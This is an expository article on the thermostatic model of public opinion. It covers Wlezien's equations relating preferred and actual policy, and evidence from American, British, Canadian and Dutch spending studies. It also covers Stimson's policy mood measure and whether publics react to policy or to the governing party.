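# Thermostatic public opinion: how publics react against the direction of policy

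## What does it mean to call the public a thermostat?

The thermostatic model is a political science theory of how public opinion and government policy affect each other. When a government does more of something, such as spending on defense, public demand for more of it falls. When the government does less, demand rises. Politicians who want to be reelected have a reason to respond to these changes, and if they do, policy cannot move very far from what people want. Christopher Wlezien (1995) set out the model in *The Public as Thermostat* and tested it on American opinion about defense and social spending.

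The comparison is with an ordinary heating system. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees while the room is at 16. The thermostat registers the difference and switches on the furnace, the room warms, and near 20 degrees the furnace goes off again. Engineers call this negative feedback: the system acts to shrink the gap between its present state and a goal, and as the gap shrinks, so does the signal to act. ("Negative" here means only that the action works against the gap. Under positive feedback the action widens it, as when a microphone stands too close to its own loudspeaker.)

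*Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien's book on the model, casts the public as the thermostat and policymakers as the furnace or air conditioner. Policy is the temperature of the room. If the model is right, people ask for change whenever policy differs from what they prefer, policymakers supply some of it, and people then ask for less change. The analogy is inexact because a simple household thermostat is either on or off, while public demand comes in degrees, and because no single person sets the public's preferred level of policy.

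### The gap between what people want and what they have

The core of the model is one subtraction:

$$R = P^* - P$$

$P$ is the policy level, or how much of a policy is in place, such as the amount of money a legislature has appropriated or the strictness of a rule. $P^*$ is the preferred level, or how much of the policy the public wants in absolute terms. $R$ is the relative preference, which is positive when the public wants more of the policy than it now has, negative when it wants less, and zero when it is content.

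Surveys almost never measure $P^*$. Hardly anyone could say how many billions the government should spend on health, so pollsters ask people to compare what they want with current policy. From 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked "Are we spending too much, too little, or about the right amount" on the military, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. The answers measure $R$ directly.

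Researchers usually summarize the answers as net support, the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much". If 45% say too little, 20% too much and 35% about right, net support is +25. Reporting only the median person's answer could miss changes in opinion. Wlezien notes that between a quarter and a half of respondents choose "about the right amount", depending on the program and the year. The median person is often in that group, and her answer could stay the same for years while opinion moved on both sides of her. Net support captures that movement, but it does not measure how strongly people feel, and Wlezien calls it imperfect.

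There is also a problem of units. Net support comes in percentage points, policy comes in dollars, and $P^*$ comes in nothing at all, since nobody has measured it. So a researcher cannot do the subtraction literally. What a researcher can test is the same equation written in changes:

$$\Delta R = \Delta P^* - \Delta P$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one year to the next. Net support should go up when the preferred level goes up and go down when policy goes up. The equation fixes the direction of each effect, and the data have to supply the size. The fall in $R$ when policy increases, and its rise when policy decreases, is the thermostatic response.

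### One reading, two possible causes

Suppose that on some common scale the public wants policy at 60 and it is now at 40, so $R$ is 20. If the government raises policy to 50, people get half of the increase they wanted and $R$ drops to 10. If policy stays at 40 but people change their minds and decide that 50 would be enough, $R$ also drops to 10. A pollster sees the same fall in both cases.

In 2010, American commentators explained a shift to the right as the result of better Republican messaging or the bad economy. The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010), a post on a political scientists' blog, raised another possibility, that government had become more active and people therefore wanted less additional activity. If so, voters need not have become more conservative, since their $P^*$ could have stayed the same.

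To separate the two causes, a researcher needs a stand-in for $P^*$. For defense, Wlezien used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it, reasoning that people want a bigger military when they see a bigger threat. For social programs, he used people's expectations about business conditions over the next five years, because earlier research had found that the public becomes more liberal when it is optimistic about the economy. With these held constant, net support still fell as appropriations rose, both for defense and for social programs as a group. The argument depends heavily on the stand-ins, because a poor one leaves some movement of $P^*$ mixed into $R$, which can look like a reaction to policy or hide a real one.

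The same ambiguity applies to policy mood, a broader measure of the common liberal or conservative movement of opinion across many issues. James Stimson estimated it from a large number of survey series. Wlezien found that average net support across his five social programs tracked mood almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), which suggests that mood too is largely a relative preference for more or less government than people already have.

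### Nobody needs to know the budget

Wlezien assumes only that some people want more spending than others, so that one could in principle line them up from least to most. The public's preference is the median of that line. One could object that most people have no idea what the government spends on anything, and Wlezien agrees that it would be absurd to imagine citizens with a specific preferred budget in their heads.

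The public can behave like a thermostat even if most people never change their answers. Suppose defense spending rises noticeably in the hypothetical example above, where 45 of 100 respondents say "too little", 35 "about right" and 20 "too much". The committed hawk still says "too little" and the pacifist still says "too much", but some people near the boundary between two answers change theirs. Five who thought spending was slightly low now find it about right, and five who were barely satisfied now find it excessive. The count becomes 40, 35 and 25, and net support falls from +25 to +15. Ninety of the 100 respondents gave the same answer as before, and nobody's preferred level of spending changed. Real survey data show a similar pattern. In Wlezien's data, the "too little" and "too much" percentages nearly mirror each other over time.

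The ten who switched did have to learn somehow that spending had risen, so the model still requires people to know something about policy, though less than the objection implies. Enough people have to be roughly right about which way policy is moving, and their errors must not all be in the same direction. Wlezien therefore expected a clear response only in fields where the news media regularly report what government is doing.

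### The loop in two equations

So far this covers only the public's side. The full model is a loop, and Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that shares its title with their later book, write it as a pair of equations. The public's response to policy is

$$R_t = a + \beta_1 P_t + \beta_2 W_t + e_t$$

Here $t$ is the year, $W$ is a proxy for the preferred level, $a$ is a constant and $e$ is everything the equation leaves out. If the public behaves like a thermostat, $\beta_1$ is negative, meaning that more policy goes with less demand for additional policy.

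The policymakers' response to the public, which political scientists call policy representation, is

$$\Delta P_t = \rho + \beta_3 R_{t-1} + \beta_4 Z_{t-1} + \mu_t$$

The left side is the change in policy. $Z$ stands for other influences, such as which party governs, while $\rho$ and $\mu$ are again a constant and an error term. If policymakers follow opinion, $\beta_3$ is positive. The equation uses last year's $R$ because governments settle most of a year's budget the year before. Soroka and Wlezien caution that a positive $\beta_3$ does not prove that politicians respond to the public, because both may be responding to something else. For example, an invasion abroad could raise both defense budgets and public demand for them.

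A stripped-down version with invented numbers makes the dynamics easier to see. Put everything on one scale, fix the preferred level at 60, and start policy at 40. Let $g$, the correction rate, be the share of the gap that policymakers close each year, here a quarter:

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + g\,R_t, \qquad g = 0.25$$

In the first year the gap is 20, so policy rises by 5, to 45. The gap is now 15, a quarter of that is 3.75, and policy rises to 48.75. Substituting into $R = P^* - P$ gives a rule for the signal, $R_{t+1} = (1-g)R_t$. Each year $R$ shrinks to three quarters of its previous size, so after $t$ years it is $20 \times 0.75^t$. The gap halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.75$, or about 2.4 years. With $g$ at 0.1 it would take about six and a half years. A $g$ above 1 means policymakers overreact. At 1.5 they would raise policy from 40 to 70, find that the public now wanted less, and cut back to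 55.

The table compares this example with two broken versions of the same loop. In one, policymakers ignore the public. In the other, policymakers respond as before but the public never notices, so it keeps demanding 20 more each year.

| Year | Working loop: $P$ | Working loop: $R$ | Policymakers ignore the public: $P$ | Policymakers ignore the public: $R$ | Public does not notice: $P$ | Public does not notice: stated demand |
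|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 2 | 48.75 | 11.25 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 51.56 | 8.44 | 40 | 20 | 55 | 20 |
| 4 | 53.67 | 6.33 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 55.25 | 4.75 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 20 |

When policymakers ignore the public, fully informed and consistent people report the same gap every year, but policy stays at 40. The public then acts like a thermometer, measuring the gap without changing it. So evidence that opinion reacts to policy does not by itself show that opinion restrains policy, which also requires a $g$ above zero. When the public does not notice policy changes, politicians who follow public opinion move policy past 60 in the fifth year because people don't tell them to stop.

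Actual governments fall between responding fully to public preferences and ignoring them. Wlezien observed that American preferences became more conservative through the 1970s and then distinctly more liberal through the 1980s. If policymakers had responded only to preferences, he reasoned, $R$ would have settled quickly and such long swings would not have appeared. A shrinking $R$ does not always mean that policymakers are responding, since the public's preferred level of policy may have drifted toward what people have become used to.

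### From cybernetics to survey data

Feedback devices are much older than the theory of them. Mayr's *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970) traced feedback through three separate lines of invention: water clocks, thermostats and windmill controls. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a general theory of control and communication in animals and machines. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who had joined Wiener's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the theory to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963).

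Deutsch's book depicted government as a control circuit, according to Seibel (2012) in *Berechnendes Regieren*. Receptors bring in information, a decision center compares it with memories of past results and issues instructions, and the effects of those instructions return as new information. His central claim was that a system that can no longer learn does not survive for long. Great power could even be a handicap, since it may make a government less sensitive to its surroundings. Around the same time, David Easton developed a more general scheme, beginning with *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* in 1957. In his scheme, citizens' demands and support go into the political system, decisions come out, and those decisions shape the next round of demands.

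These were diagrams more than testable theories. Seibel writes that political cybernetics mostly failed because societies do not agree on where to set the goal. Wlezien's model avoids this problem by using whatever the median person wants as the goal and letting it change. He also chose a field where both policy and opinion could be measured. The federal government appropriates money every year, and from 1973 annual surveys measured whether people thought that money was too much or too little. Wlezien could therefore estimate Easton's arrow from decisions back to demands as a coefficient, which could turn out to have the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts. Because the model takes the median person's preference as the goal, it cannot show whether that preference is sensible.

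### Why a responsive public matters

Wlezien thought democratic accountability depended on people noticing what government did. Otherwise, politicians would not be rewarded for giving people what they wanted or punished for refusing. In *The Thermostatic Model*, a chapter of their book, Soroka and Wlezien (2009) add that without a responsive public, opinion would be of little use even to a politician who sincerely wanted to follow it. If 45% of people said "too little" about school spending whether the budget had just doubled or just halved, the figure might reflect a general fondness for schools, but it would not help a legislator write next year's budget.

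One can accept this and still doubt that politicians should always follow the polls. Edmund Burke, whose career opens Soroka and Wlezien's book, told the electors of Bristol that a representative should seek their advice but not treat it as an instruction. By 1780 he had annoyed them so much that he withdrew from the election rather than face certain defeat. The thermostatic model does not settle whether Burke was right, but even a representative who treats constituents' views only as advice needs that advice to take account of what the government has already done.

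## What does the evidence on spending and regulation show?

The clearest evidence comes from American defense spending. Wlezien compared yearly changes in net support for defense spending with changes in defense appropriations from 1977 to 1991, which gave him 15 observations. With dislike of the Soviet Union held constant, a 1% rise in inflation-adjusted appropriations lowered net support by about 2.7 points. This estimate is more than six times its standard error of 0.41, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. Researchers generally take an estimate seriously once it is about twice its standard error.

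Net support would also have risen by 11.5 points a year if neither appropriations nor feelings about the Soviet Union had changed. Appropriations therefore had to grow by 4.3% a year to keep net support steady, and growth of 5% would have lowered it by about 2 points. So people could start asking for more defense spending without any cut, because the budget was growing too slowly for them.

An appropriation is legal permission to spend, and the payments themselves, called outlays, follow later. Wlezien also tested outlays and the president's budget requests, and neither had an effect of its own. People were reacting to appropriations decisions, which they must have heard about, directly or indirectly, through the news.

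This timing may explain why Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett found no reaction to defense policy in a 1992 study. They combined all of a year's polls into one figure. According to Wlezien, most of the reaction to next year's appropriations already appears in December polls, just after the decisions, so a yearly average mixes opinion from before and after the decisions. Hartley and Russett also left out the public's response to appropriations for the current fiscal year.

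The result holds up in several checks. Excluding 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, gives a coefficient of −2.46, and adding 1974 to 1976 gives −2.26. Even without the stand-in for the preferred level, the correlation between appropriations and net support is −0.56. But fifteen observations are very few, and short series can produce misleading results that these checks would not catch.

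### Social programs

For social spending, Wlezien pooled data on five programs into 75 observations. Education, health and the environment match headings in the federal budget. For welfare, he used the "income security" heading minus retirement, disability and unemployment insurance. For cities, he used community and regional development minus disaster relief.

He found that support for spending on a program barely reacted to that program's own budget. The pooled coefficient was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Welfare was the exception, at −0.14 (standard error 0.06), while the other four programs ranged from −0.01 to −0.06. When he instead used total appropriations for all five programs, the coefficient was −0.18 (0.04) and about the same for every program. Even support for welfare spending responded more to the total than to the welfare budget.

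Political scientists call this a global response, a reaction to the sum of policy across several fields. A specific response is a reaction to policy in one field. Wlezien suggested that people hear that a president has cut "social programs" but rarely learn what happened to the education budget.

The reaction was also much smaller than for defense. A 10% increase in total social appropriations lowered net support by only 1.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of an ordinary poll and so too small to detect in a single year's results.

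Wlezien found no reliable response on foreign aid or space exploration. On crime, the estimate had the expected sign but was too uncertain to be reliable (−0.09, with a standard error of 0.08). He thought people cared and learned less about these fields. That is plausible, but he also had no good proxy for the preferred level in any of them, so he could have missed a real response.

### Guns and butter

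When Americans wanted more spending on defense, they tended to want less on social programs. To find out whether one caused the other, Wlezien estimated how much the Soviet threat changed the public's preferred level of defense spending each year, and added this estimate to the equation for social programs. For every 10 points the threat added to demand for defense spending, net support for each social program fell by about 1 point. Support for school spending could therefore drop because of the Soviet threat, even if nothing about schools had changed.

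He then tested whether demand for social programs affected demand for defense, using economic expectations to predict the former, and found no significant effect. He concluded that the trade-off ran only one way. In his account, the public seemed to have an overall level of spending in mind and to first set aside what it thought defense needed. But the evidence that the trade-off ran only one way is weak. The reverse coefficient was also −0.10, but its standard error was 0.86, so the effect could be large or zero.

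### Does the defense budget follow opinion?

So far this is only the public's half of the loop. Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, estimated the other half for defense. Leaving out the error term, his equation for the yearly percentage growth of appropriations is

$$\text{growth}_t = -3.15 + 10.26 \times \text{Republican president}_{t-1} + 0.35 \times \text{net support}_{t-1}$$

The middle variable is 1 under a Republican president and 0 under a Democrat. Appropriations grew 3.5 percentage points faster the year after net support was 10 points higher, and another 10 points faster under a Republican president. The same article also found that the public responded to appropriations, with net support changing by −1.90 points for each 1% increase. That response is weaker than the −2.70 above, and it falls to −1.57 after allowing for 1982, when appropriations jumped and support dropped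 sharply.

These estimates allow a rough calculation of where the loop would settle. In this version, appropriations had to grow by about 3.7% a year to keep net support for more defense spending steady. The equation gives that much growth when net support is about +20 under a Democratic president and about −10 under a Republican. At those levels the public still wants more defense spending under Democrats and less under Republicans, so opinion limits how far each party can go but doesn't erase the difference between them.

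### The United States, Britain and Canada

Soroka and Wlezien extended the test to Britain and Canada in their 2004 working paper. Pollsters in all three countries had asked nearly the same question about spending, though not every year. In Britain, Gallup asked it in only 13 different years. To fill the gaps, they drew a straight line between neighboring polls, which they said mostly made the estimates look more reliable. They also had to use outlays, because Britain and Canada did not publish comparable figures for appropriations.

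The original coefficients measure the public's response in points per billion dollars or pounds, which makes people look less responsive to large programs than to small ones. The table converts these coefficients into percentages of each program's average budget. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country and field | Public response: change in net support when spending is 1% higher (points) | Policy representation: change in spending after net support is 10 points higher (% of average budget) |
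|---|---|---|
| US, defense | −0.65 | +1.5 |
| US, welfare | −0.78 | +3.8 |
| US, health | −0.10 | +7.6 |
| US, education | −0.15 | +4.2 |
| US, environment | −0.35 | +5.6 |
| US, big cities | −0.14 | +4.1* |
| Britain, defense | −2.52 | +1.7 |
| Britain, health | −0.84 | +1.7 |
| Britain, education | −1.13 | +1.5* |
| Britain, roads and transport | −0.21* | +1.7* |
| Canada, defense | −0.42* | +2.3* |
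| Canada, welfare | −0.72 | +6.0 |
| Canada, health | −0.19* | +1.6 |
| Canada, education | −0.26* | +0.6* |
| Canada, environment | −0.44 | +1.0* |
| Canada, transport | −0.33* | −1.2* |

The first column is more reliable for comparing fields within a country than for comparing countries. The American and Canadian figures measure only the immediate effect, because their equations include a carryover of part of each year's opinion into the next. Most of the British figures measure the whole effect.

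In the United States, net support fell in all six fields when spending rose, whereas the 1995 result was that support for most social programs did not respond to their own budgets. Both results can hold because spending on different programs often moves together, so a program's own budget can serve as a rough measure of the total. Soroka and Wlezien therefore split each budget into a part shared with other domestic programs and a part specific to that program. American opinion on education and the environment responded only to the shared part, while opinion on welfare also responded to the specific part. The response on health was hard to judge because the health budget moved almost exactly with the shared part.

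By this test, the British public was better informed, reacting to what was particular to health and to education, though not to roads. The Canadian results are much less consistent. The public responded clearly to an area's own budget only for welfare and the environment, and when Soroka and Wlezien isolated what was particular to each area, only the response on welfare remained. The defense result appears only when the equation omits a time trend. With the trend included, the coefficient turns positive but is not significant. Soroka and Wlezien had expected the weakest response in Canada because federal and provincial governments share responsibility there, and they later examined that explanation using Canadian welfare policy in *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* (Wlezien and Soroka 2010).

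The second column shows whether policymakers followed public opinion. Wlezien argued in 2004 that politicians would do so in the fields where the public notices policy, because ignoring opinion there is risky. In the United States the two columns roughly match, except for big cities, where the public reacted to policy but policymakers did not reliably follow opinion.

The American estimates of policy representation depend, however, on whether the equations include public debt. Soroka and Wlezien included it at first. With debt in the equations, the effect of opinion on defense outlays was less than a fifth as large as without it and was not significant, and the effect on education also lost significance. They removed debt because it moved so closely with party control, and because higher debt appeared to raise domestic spending, which made little sense to them. Those are reasonable grounds,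 but they made the choice after seeing the results. I give the defense finding more weight than the education one, because opinion still had a clear effect on defense appropriations when debt was included.

In Britain, the public reacted strongly to education spending, but ministers did not reliably adjust that spending to what the public wanted. British governments looked more responsive when Soroka and Wlezien added the domestic programs together. Rising demand for public services led to more spending overall, but ministers seemed to choose whether the money went to hospitals, schools or roads.

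Multiplying the two effects for domestic spending as a whole gives the correction rate, the $g$ of the earlier example, which was about 0.31 in the United States, 0.29 in Britain and 0.09 in Canada. At those rates, half of a gap would disappear in about two years in the United States and Britain and in about seven in Canada. These half-lives are rough because they combine two uncertain estimates from at most 26 observations. Soroka and Wlezien reached the same broad conclusion in their 2010 book, that policy follows preferences and that voters push back when governments go too far.

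### Coalition government in the Netherlands

All three of those countries elect legislators by plurality, so the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. The Netherlands uses proportional representation and has coalition governments. *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections* (McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle, 2022) compared the Netherlands with Britain over about four decades, up to 2015.

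They measured policy as government spending outside defense and debt interest, as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Spending on unemployment benefits rises in a recession even without a policy change, so they removed the automatic effect of unemployment. They measured opinion by combining many survey questions about taxes, spending and inequality into a yearly measure of mood. Its unit is the standard deviation, which is roughly a typical departure from the average.

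The British and Dutch publics both moved against policy. When spending rose by one percentage point of GDP, mood moved to the right by 0.23 standard deviations in Britain and 0.08 in the Netherlands. The British estimate is firm, but the Dutch one is only a little over twice its standard error and describes a long-run relationship, with no visible effect in the year of the change. To explain the weaker Dutch response, McGann and colleagues suggest that Dutch parties negotiate policy for so long that the result already includes concessions to its opponents. They also point out that Dutch governments adjust sooner, so opinion has less time to build up against them.

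Policy responded quite differently in the two countries. After one year in which public mood was one standard deviation further left, Dutch spending rose by 0.96 points of GDP over the next four years, mostly in the third. The British figure was 0.44 points. The party of the Dutch prime minister made no statistically reliable difference. In Britain, the prime minister's party mattered more than opinion. With mood at its average, spending fell by 0.89 points a year under Conservative governments and rose by 0.63 under Labour.

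On these estimates, mood had to move two standard deviations to the left before a Conservative government would stop cutting. The authors think Britain was close to that point in the 1990s, after more than ten years of Conservative rule. Voters could have removed the government earlier, but a small advantage in perceived competence outweighed a large disagreement over spending. British policy could therefore overshoot what the public wanted for years, then overshoot in the other direction under the next government.

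The same multiplication as before gives a correction rate of about 0.10 for Britain and 0.08 for the Netherlands. I was surprised that the rates are so similar, since Dutch spending follows opinion much more closely, but the weaker Dutch public response roughly offsets the stronger policy response. Britain differs mainly in how hard each new government pushes spending in its own direction. The British rate is only a third of Soroka and Wlezien's, which may reflect the different measures and years, so the evidence for a loop in Britain is better than the evidence for any particular correction rate.

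### Policies without a budget line

All of these estimates concern money, but many policies cost the government very little. Suppose a new law makes factories install chimney filters at their own expense. The environmental budget hardly changes, but if people notice the law and decide the government is now doing enough, net support for environmental spending may fall. A researcher who looks only at the budget would see opinion change without any apparent change in policy, and could mistake a thermostatic response for a change in how much environmental protection people want.

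Wlezien had a related problem in 1995. He left out the survey questions on drug addiction and the condition of Black Americans because neither topic neatly matched a set of appropriations.

To test the model on regulation, researchers need a measure of policy other than spending. They can count the rules in force, but this gives a minor amendment the same weight as a ban. Experts can instead rate how strict the rules are, though a rating may stay the same for years, leaving few changes for opinion to react to. Enforcement figures, such as inspections, fines or refused permits, change more often, but they also depend on how people behave.

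This last difficulty arises with asylum in Britain, to which Will Jennings applied the thermostatic model in 2009. The number of refusals can rise because officials have become stricter or because more people have applied. The refusal rate accounts for the number of applicants, but it still changes if their circumstances change.

The survey question also has to match the measure. Someone who thinks the government spends too little on border control may still find the rules too strict. Even a good test would give a result in points of opinion per rule, or per step on a scale of strictness, which is not directly comparable with −2.70 points per 1% of the defense budget.

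The spending results may not carry over to regulation. Legislators have to pass a budget every year, which gives journalists a regular occasion to report whether spending rose or fell. A rule can stay in force for decades without another vote, so I suspect people react to a new rule while it is in the news and much less to the slow tightening or loosening of an old one.

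## Does the public react to policy or to the party in power?

Budgets and governing parties tend to change together. Democratic presidents and Labour prime ministers usually favor more social spending than their opponents, so when support for spending falls under them, the public could be reacting to the spending or to the party label. Someone who has read that the education budget grew and someone who knows only that a Democrat is president may both tell a pollster that the government now does enough. The second person's answer is a party-cued response, a shift against the party in power without knowing what policy has changed.

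Much of the evidence on this question uses policy mood, Stimson's index of liberal and conservative opinion.

### How Stimson measures mood

Pollsters change their questions as politics changes, so few questions run for decades. In *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, Stimson (2017) estimated American mood for 1952 to 2016 from 154 questions. A complete record of every question in every year would have had 10,010 entries, but he had 3,308. He could not just average the available results each year, because some proposals are more popular than others and the average would move whenever pollsters switched topics.

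He therefore compares answers to each question only with answers to the same question in other years. For each poll, he calculates liberal answers as a percentage of all liberal and conservative answers, leaving out neutral ones. He then divides one year's percentage by another's. Suppose liberal answers rise from 50% to 55% on a health insurance question and from 30% to 33% on a welfare question. The levels differ, but both ratios are 1.10, so both questions indicate the same movement.

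To join the ratios into one series, Stimson gives the last year an arbitrary score of 100. If the earlier of the last two years averages 0.92 of the later one on the questions asked in both, it scores 92, and he works backward from there. He also does the calculation forward from the first year and averages the two results, because each direction gives too much weight to the years it starts from. He smooths the series as he goes because he thinks some of the year-to-year variation is only sampling error.

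Some questions reflect the common movement better than others, so he weights them:

$$\hat{C}_t = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2\, r_{it}}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

$\hat{C}_t$ is the estimate of mood in year $t$, $r_{it}$ is the score that question $i$ implies for that year, and $h_i^2$ is the share of the question's variation it has in common with mood. Because these shares are not known in advance, the program starts by treating every question as a perfect measure of mood. It estimates mood, measures how closely each question follows the estimate, and uses the results as new weights, repeating these steps until the weights stop changing. Stimson then converts the series back into percentages, so a mood of 60 means that the typical question, after weighting, drew 60% liberal answers.

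The method recovers common movement well. When Stimson tested it on artificial polls with a known underlying path, its estimates correlated with that path at 0.98 or better. But common movement usually accounts for less than 40% of the variation in such a diverse set of questions, so mood can move left while opinion on a particular issue moves right.

Many of the questions in Stimson's index ask whether government should do more or less than it does now, which could build a reaction to policy into the index. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw made an index without such questions. It still correlated with Stimson's at 0.78 for 1992 to 2012, so the wording cannot account for most of the movement. Either the public's preferred level of policy moves too, or people have current policy in mind even when the question does not mention it.

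### Mood under left and right governments

The most and least liberal years in American public mood fit a reaction against the president's party. Reason (2019) listed the least liberal years as 1952, 1980, 1981, 1982 and 1969. The lowest, 1952, came after almost twenty years of Democratic presidents, and 1980 was Jimmy Carter's last full year in office. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) listed the two most liberal years in the series up to then as 2018, in Donald Trump's first term, and 1961, just after Dwight Eisenhower's eight years. But mood does not turn at once, since 1981 and 1982 were among the least liberal years despite a Republican president.

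The main study of this cycle is *The Macro Polity* (2002), by Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson. They treated American politics as a system in which mood, elections and policy affect one another. According to a summary of the American research in *The Moving Centre*, by Bartle, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Stimson (2010), mood responded to unemployment and inflation, the distance between the average voter and the candidates affected presidential elections, and policy followed earlier movements in mood. *The Macro Polity* also found that the public seemed to react against governments even when they were not doing much, which bears on whether people react to policy or to the party in power.

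Bartle and his coauthors applied the same method to Britain, using 349 questions asked 2,482 times between 1950 and 2005. British opinion generally drifted right from the 1950s until 1979, moved left under the Conservatives until 1997, and then drifted right again under Labour. The last two shifts could be reactions to either party or policy. The drift before 1979 is harder to explain by party alone, because the Conservatives governed for about 17 of those years, from 1951 to 1964 and from 1970 to 1974. The state generally grew during that earlier period, which fits a reaction to policy. But the early data are thin, with only one question available in 1950 and one in 1956, and the economy may also have influenced opinion.

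*Policy accommodation versus electoral turnover* (Bartle, Dellepiane Avellaneda and McGann, 2018) later extended the British series to 2015 and added policy to the equation. It found that mood moved right when non-military spending took a larger share of the economy (a coefficient of −0.59) and when the average direct tax on a man with a median income rose (−0.37). Mood moved left when unemployment rose (0.86). People can see a tax increase on their own payslips without following the news.

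The equation for mood did not include the governing party, however. Labour governments, as their reputation suggests, raised domestic spending by 0.5 to 0.7% of GDP a year more than Conservative ones, so a voter who guessed the direction of spending from the prime minister's party would usually have been right. The British results are therefore good evidence that mood moves against government activity, but they cannot show how voters knew what the government was doing.

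### Guessing policy from the party

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that voters mostly guess the direction of policy from which party holds the White House. They think the thermostatic model works, but find this strange because most research describes citizens as paying little attention to politics. In their version, which they call the implied thermostatic model, people need to know only which party is in power and that Democrats want government to do more while Republicans want it to do less.

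People do seem to know where leading politicians stand on government spending. When a national election survey asked people to place Joe Biden and Donald Trump on a scale of government services and spending, the most common answers put the two men at opposite ends.

Atkinson and colleagues' main example is the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance reform. Its requirement to buy insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one that Mitt Romney, a Republican, had championed in Massachusetts. Americans nevertheless saw the law as clearly liberal, which Atkinson and colleagues attribute to Obama's backing and the almost entirely Democratic vote for it. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the law also expanded public health coverage and subsidies, so someone who had read it could have called it liberal too.

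*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by the same four authors (Coggins, Stimson and two colleagues), explains how this guessing would produce cycles. In a simple example, voters are placed on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, with Democratic policy at 30 and Republican policy at 70. A third of voters are to the left of 30, a third are in between, and a third are to the right of 70. Only the left-hand third wants government to do more under a Democrat, but the middle third joins them under a Republican, so support for more government doubles from 33% to 67% without anyone changing their mind. Real swings are smaller and slower, because many people are content with current policy and parties need years to change it.

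The theory also implies that the cycle should appear only on some issues. The parties disagree year after year on taxes, welfare and business regulation, so the president's party is a useful clue to the direction of policy. Democratic and Republican governments make much the same decisions on the space program and national parks, so people can't infer policy on these issues from the party in power. Support for equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people, including same-sex marriage, rose for decades under both parties because social movements changed people's minds and younger generations replaced older ones.

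To test this, the authors split Stimson's collection of polls into 66 series on separate topics, drawing on 364 questions that pollsters asked a total of 7,693 times. For each topic they calculated the average yearly change in liberal opinion, reversing its sign under Republican presidents. A negative average means opinion moved away from the president's party. The table gives the working paper's results, with averages in percentage points a year.

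| Kind of issue | Examples | Series tested | Series moving away from the president's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties regularly disagree | Taxation (−0.69), health (−0.48), social welfare (−0.80) | 21 | 20, of which 11 are statistically significant |
| Parties mostly agree, or disagree only at times | Social Security (−0.08), public lands (+0.19), space program (+0.89) | 10 | 4, none significant |
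| Long-term cultural change | Equal rights for Black Americans (−0.10), for women (+0.08) | 3 | 1, not significant |

At 0.8 points a year, opinion on social welfare would move more than 6 points against a president in two terms. Eleven results are significant under a lenient, one-sided test, but only eight would be under a two-sided test. Still, if the series were independent, 20 of 21 would be far too many to be luck, but many of them overlap. The researchers sorted the issues by judgment, without looking at the results, and present the tables more as illustrations of a pattern than as formal tests.

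The pattern is convincing, but it does not show that people react to the president's party rather than to policy, because the test doesn't measure policy. If Democratic presidents do expand welfare, a public that watched the welfare budget closely would produce the same −0.80. The second group of issues doesn't separate the explanations either. Where both parties make the same decisions, policy wouldn't shift when the presidency changes hands, so a well-informed public would have no reason to react.

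### Putting spending and party in the same equation

A better test measures both policy and the party in power. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) uses the General Social Survey to compare net support for spending on education, the environment, health and welfare with appropriations in each field from 1976 to 2019. Support in the four fields tends to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.55, and the paper tries to explain why.

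They considered four explanations. Economic growth might raise the preferred level of spending in every field. Budgets in different fields might move together, with people reacting to each one separately. People might instead have a global response, reacting in every field to total social spending. Or they might react to the president's party. The equation includes a variable for each explanation, as well as the previous year's net support.

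A field's own budget had no statistically reliable effect once total social spending was in the equation. The coefficient for the total was −24.33 per trillion dollars in 2012 prices, so an extra $100 billion lowered net support by about 2.4 points in the same year. With the president's party added to the equation, net support was 3.07 points lower under Democrats, other things being equal. The effect of spending shrank by about an eighth, to −21.05, and remained just as reliable, whereas it should have mostly disappeared if people had been reacting only to the party label.

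People reacted to both policy and the party in power. By these estimates, having a Democrat instead of a Republican in the White House lowered support for social spending about as much as an extra $146 billion in spending did. Wlezien's 1995 study found no party effect, and the paper attributes the difference to party cues becoming more important since then.

Support for social spending also rose with GDP, apparently because people want to spend more on public programs as the country gets richer. Americans' preferred level of social spending has therefore risen a great deal since the 1970s, and much of the increase in actual spending has only kept pace with it.

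This last result is also the one most open to challenge. GDP and total social spending grew almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.95. Without GDP in the model, the coefficient for spending turns positive, to 2.78, which taken literally would mean that spending makes people want more of it. Van Hauwaert and colleagues reply that the model implies this, because $R$ is the difference between two things that were both growing, and looking at only one of them is misleading. That is a fair answer, but the result then depends on GDP being a decent stand-in for the preferred level. It helps that in their model of average support across the four fields, the estimated effect of spending barely changed when they added a time trend.

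Among the four fields, support for spending on the environment and health clearly responded to total spending, but the response for welfare was too uncertain to rely on. Support for education spending did not respond reliably to GDP, total spending or the president's party. Atkinson and colleagues also found no reaction to the president's party on education, which they had put among the issues without a steady party divide.

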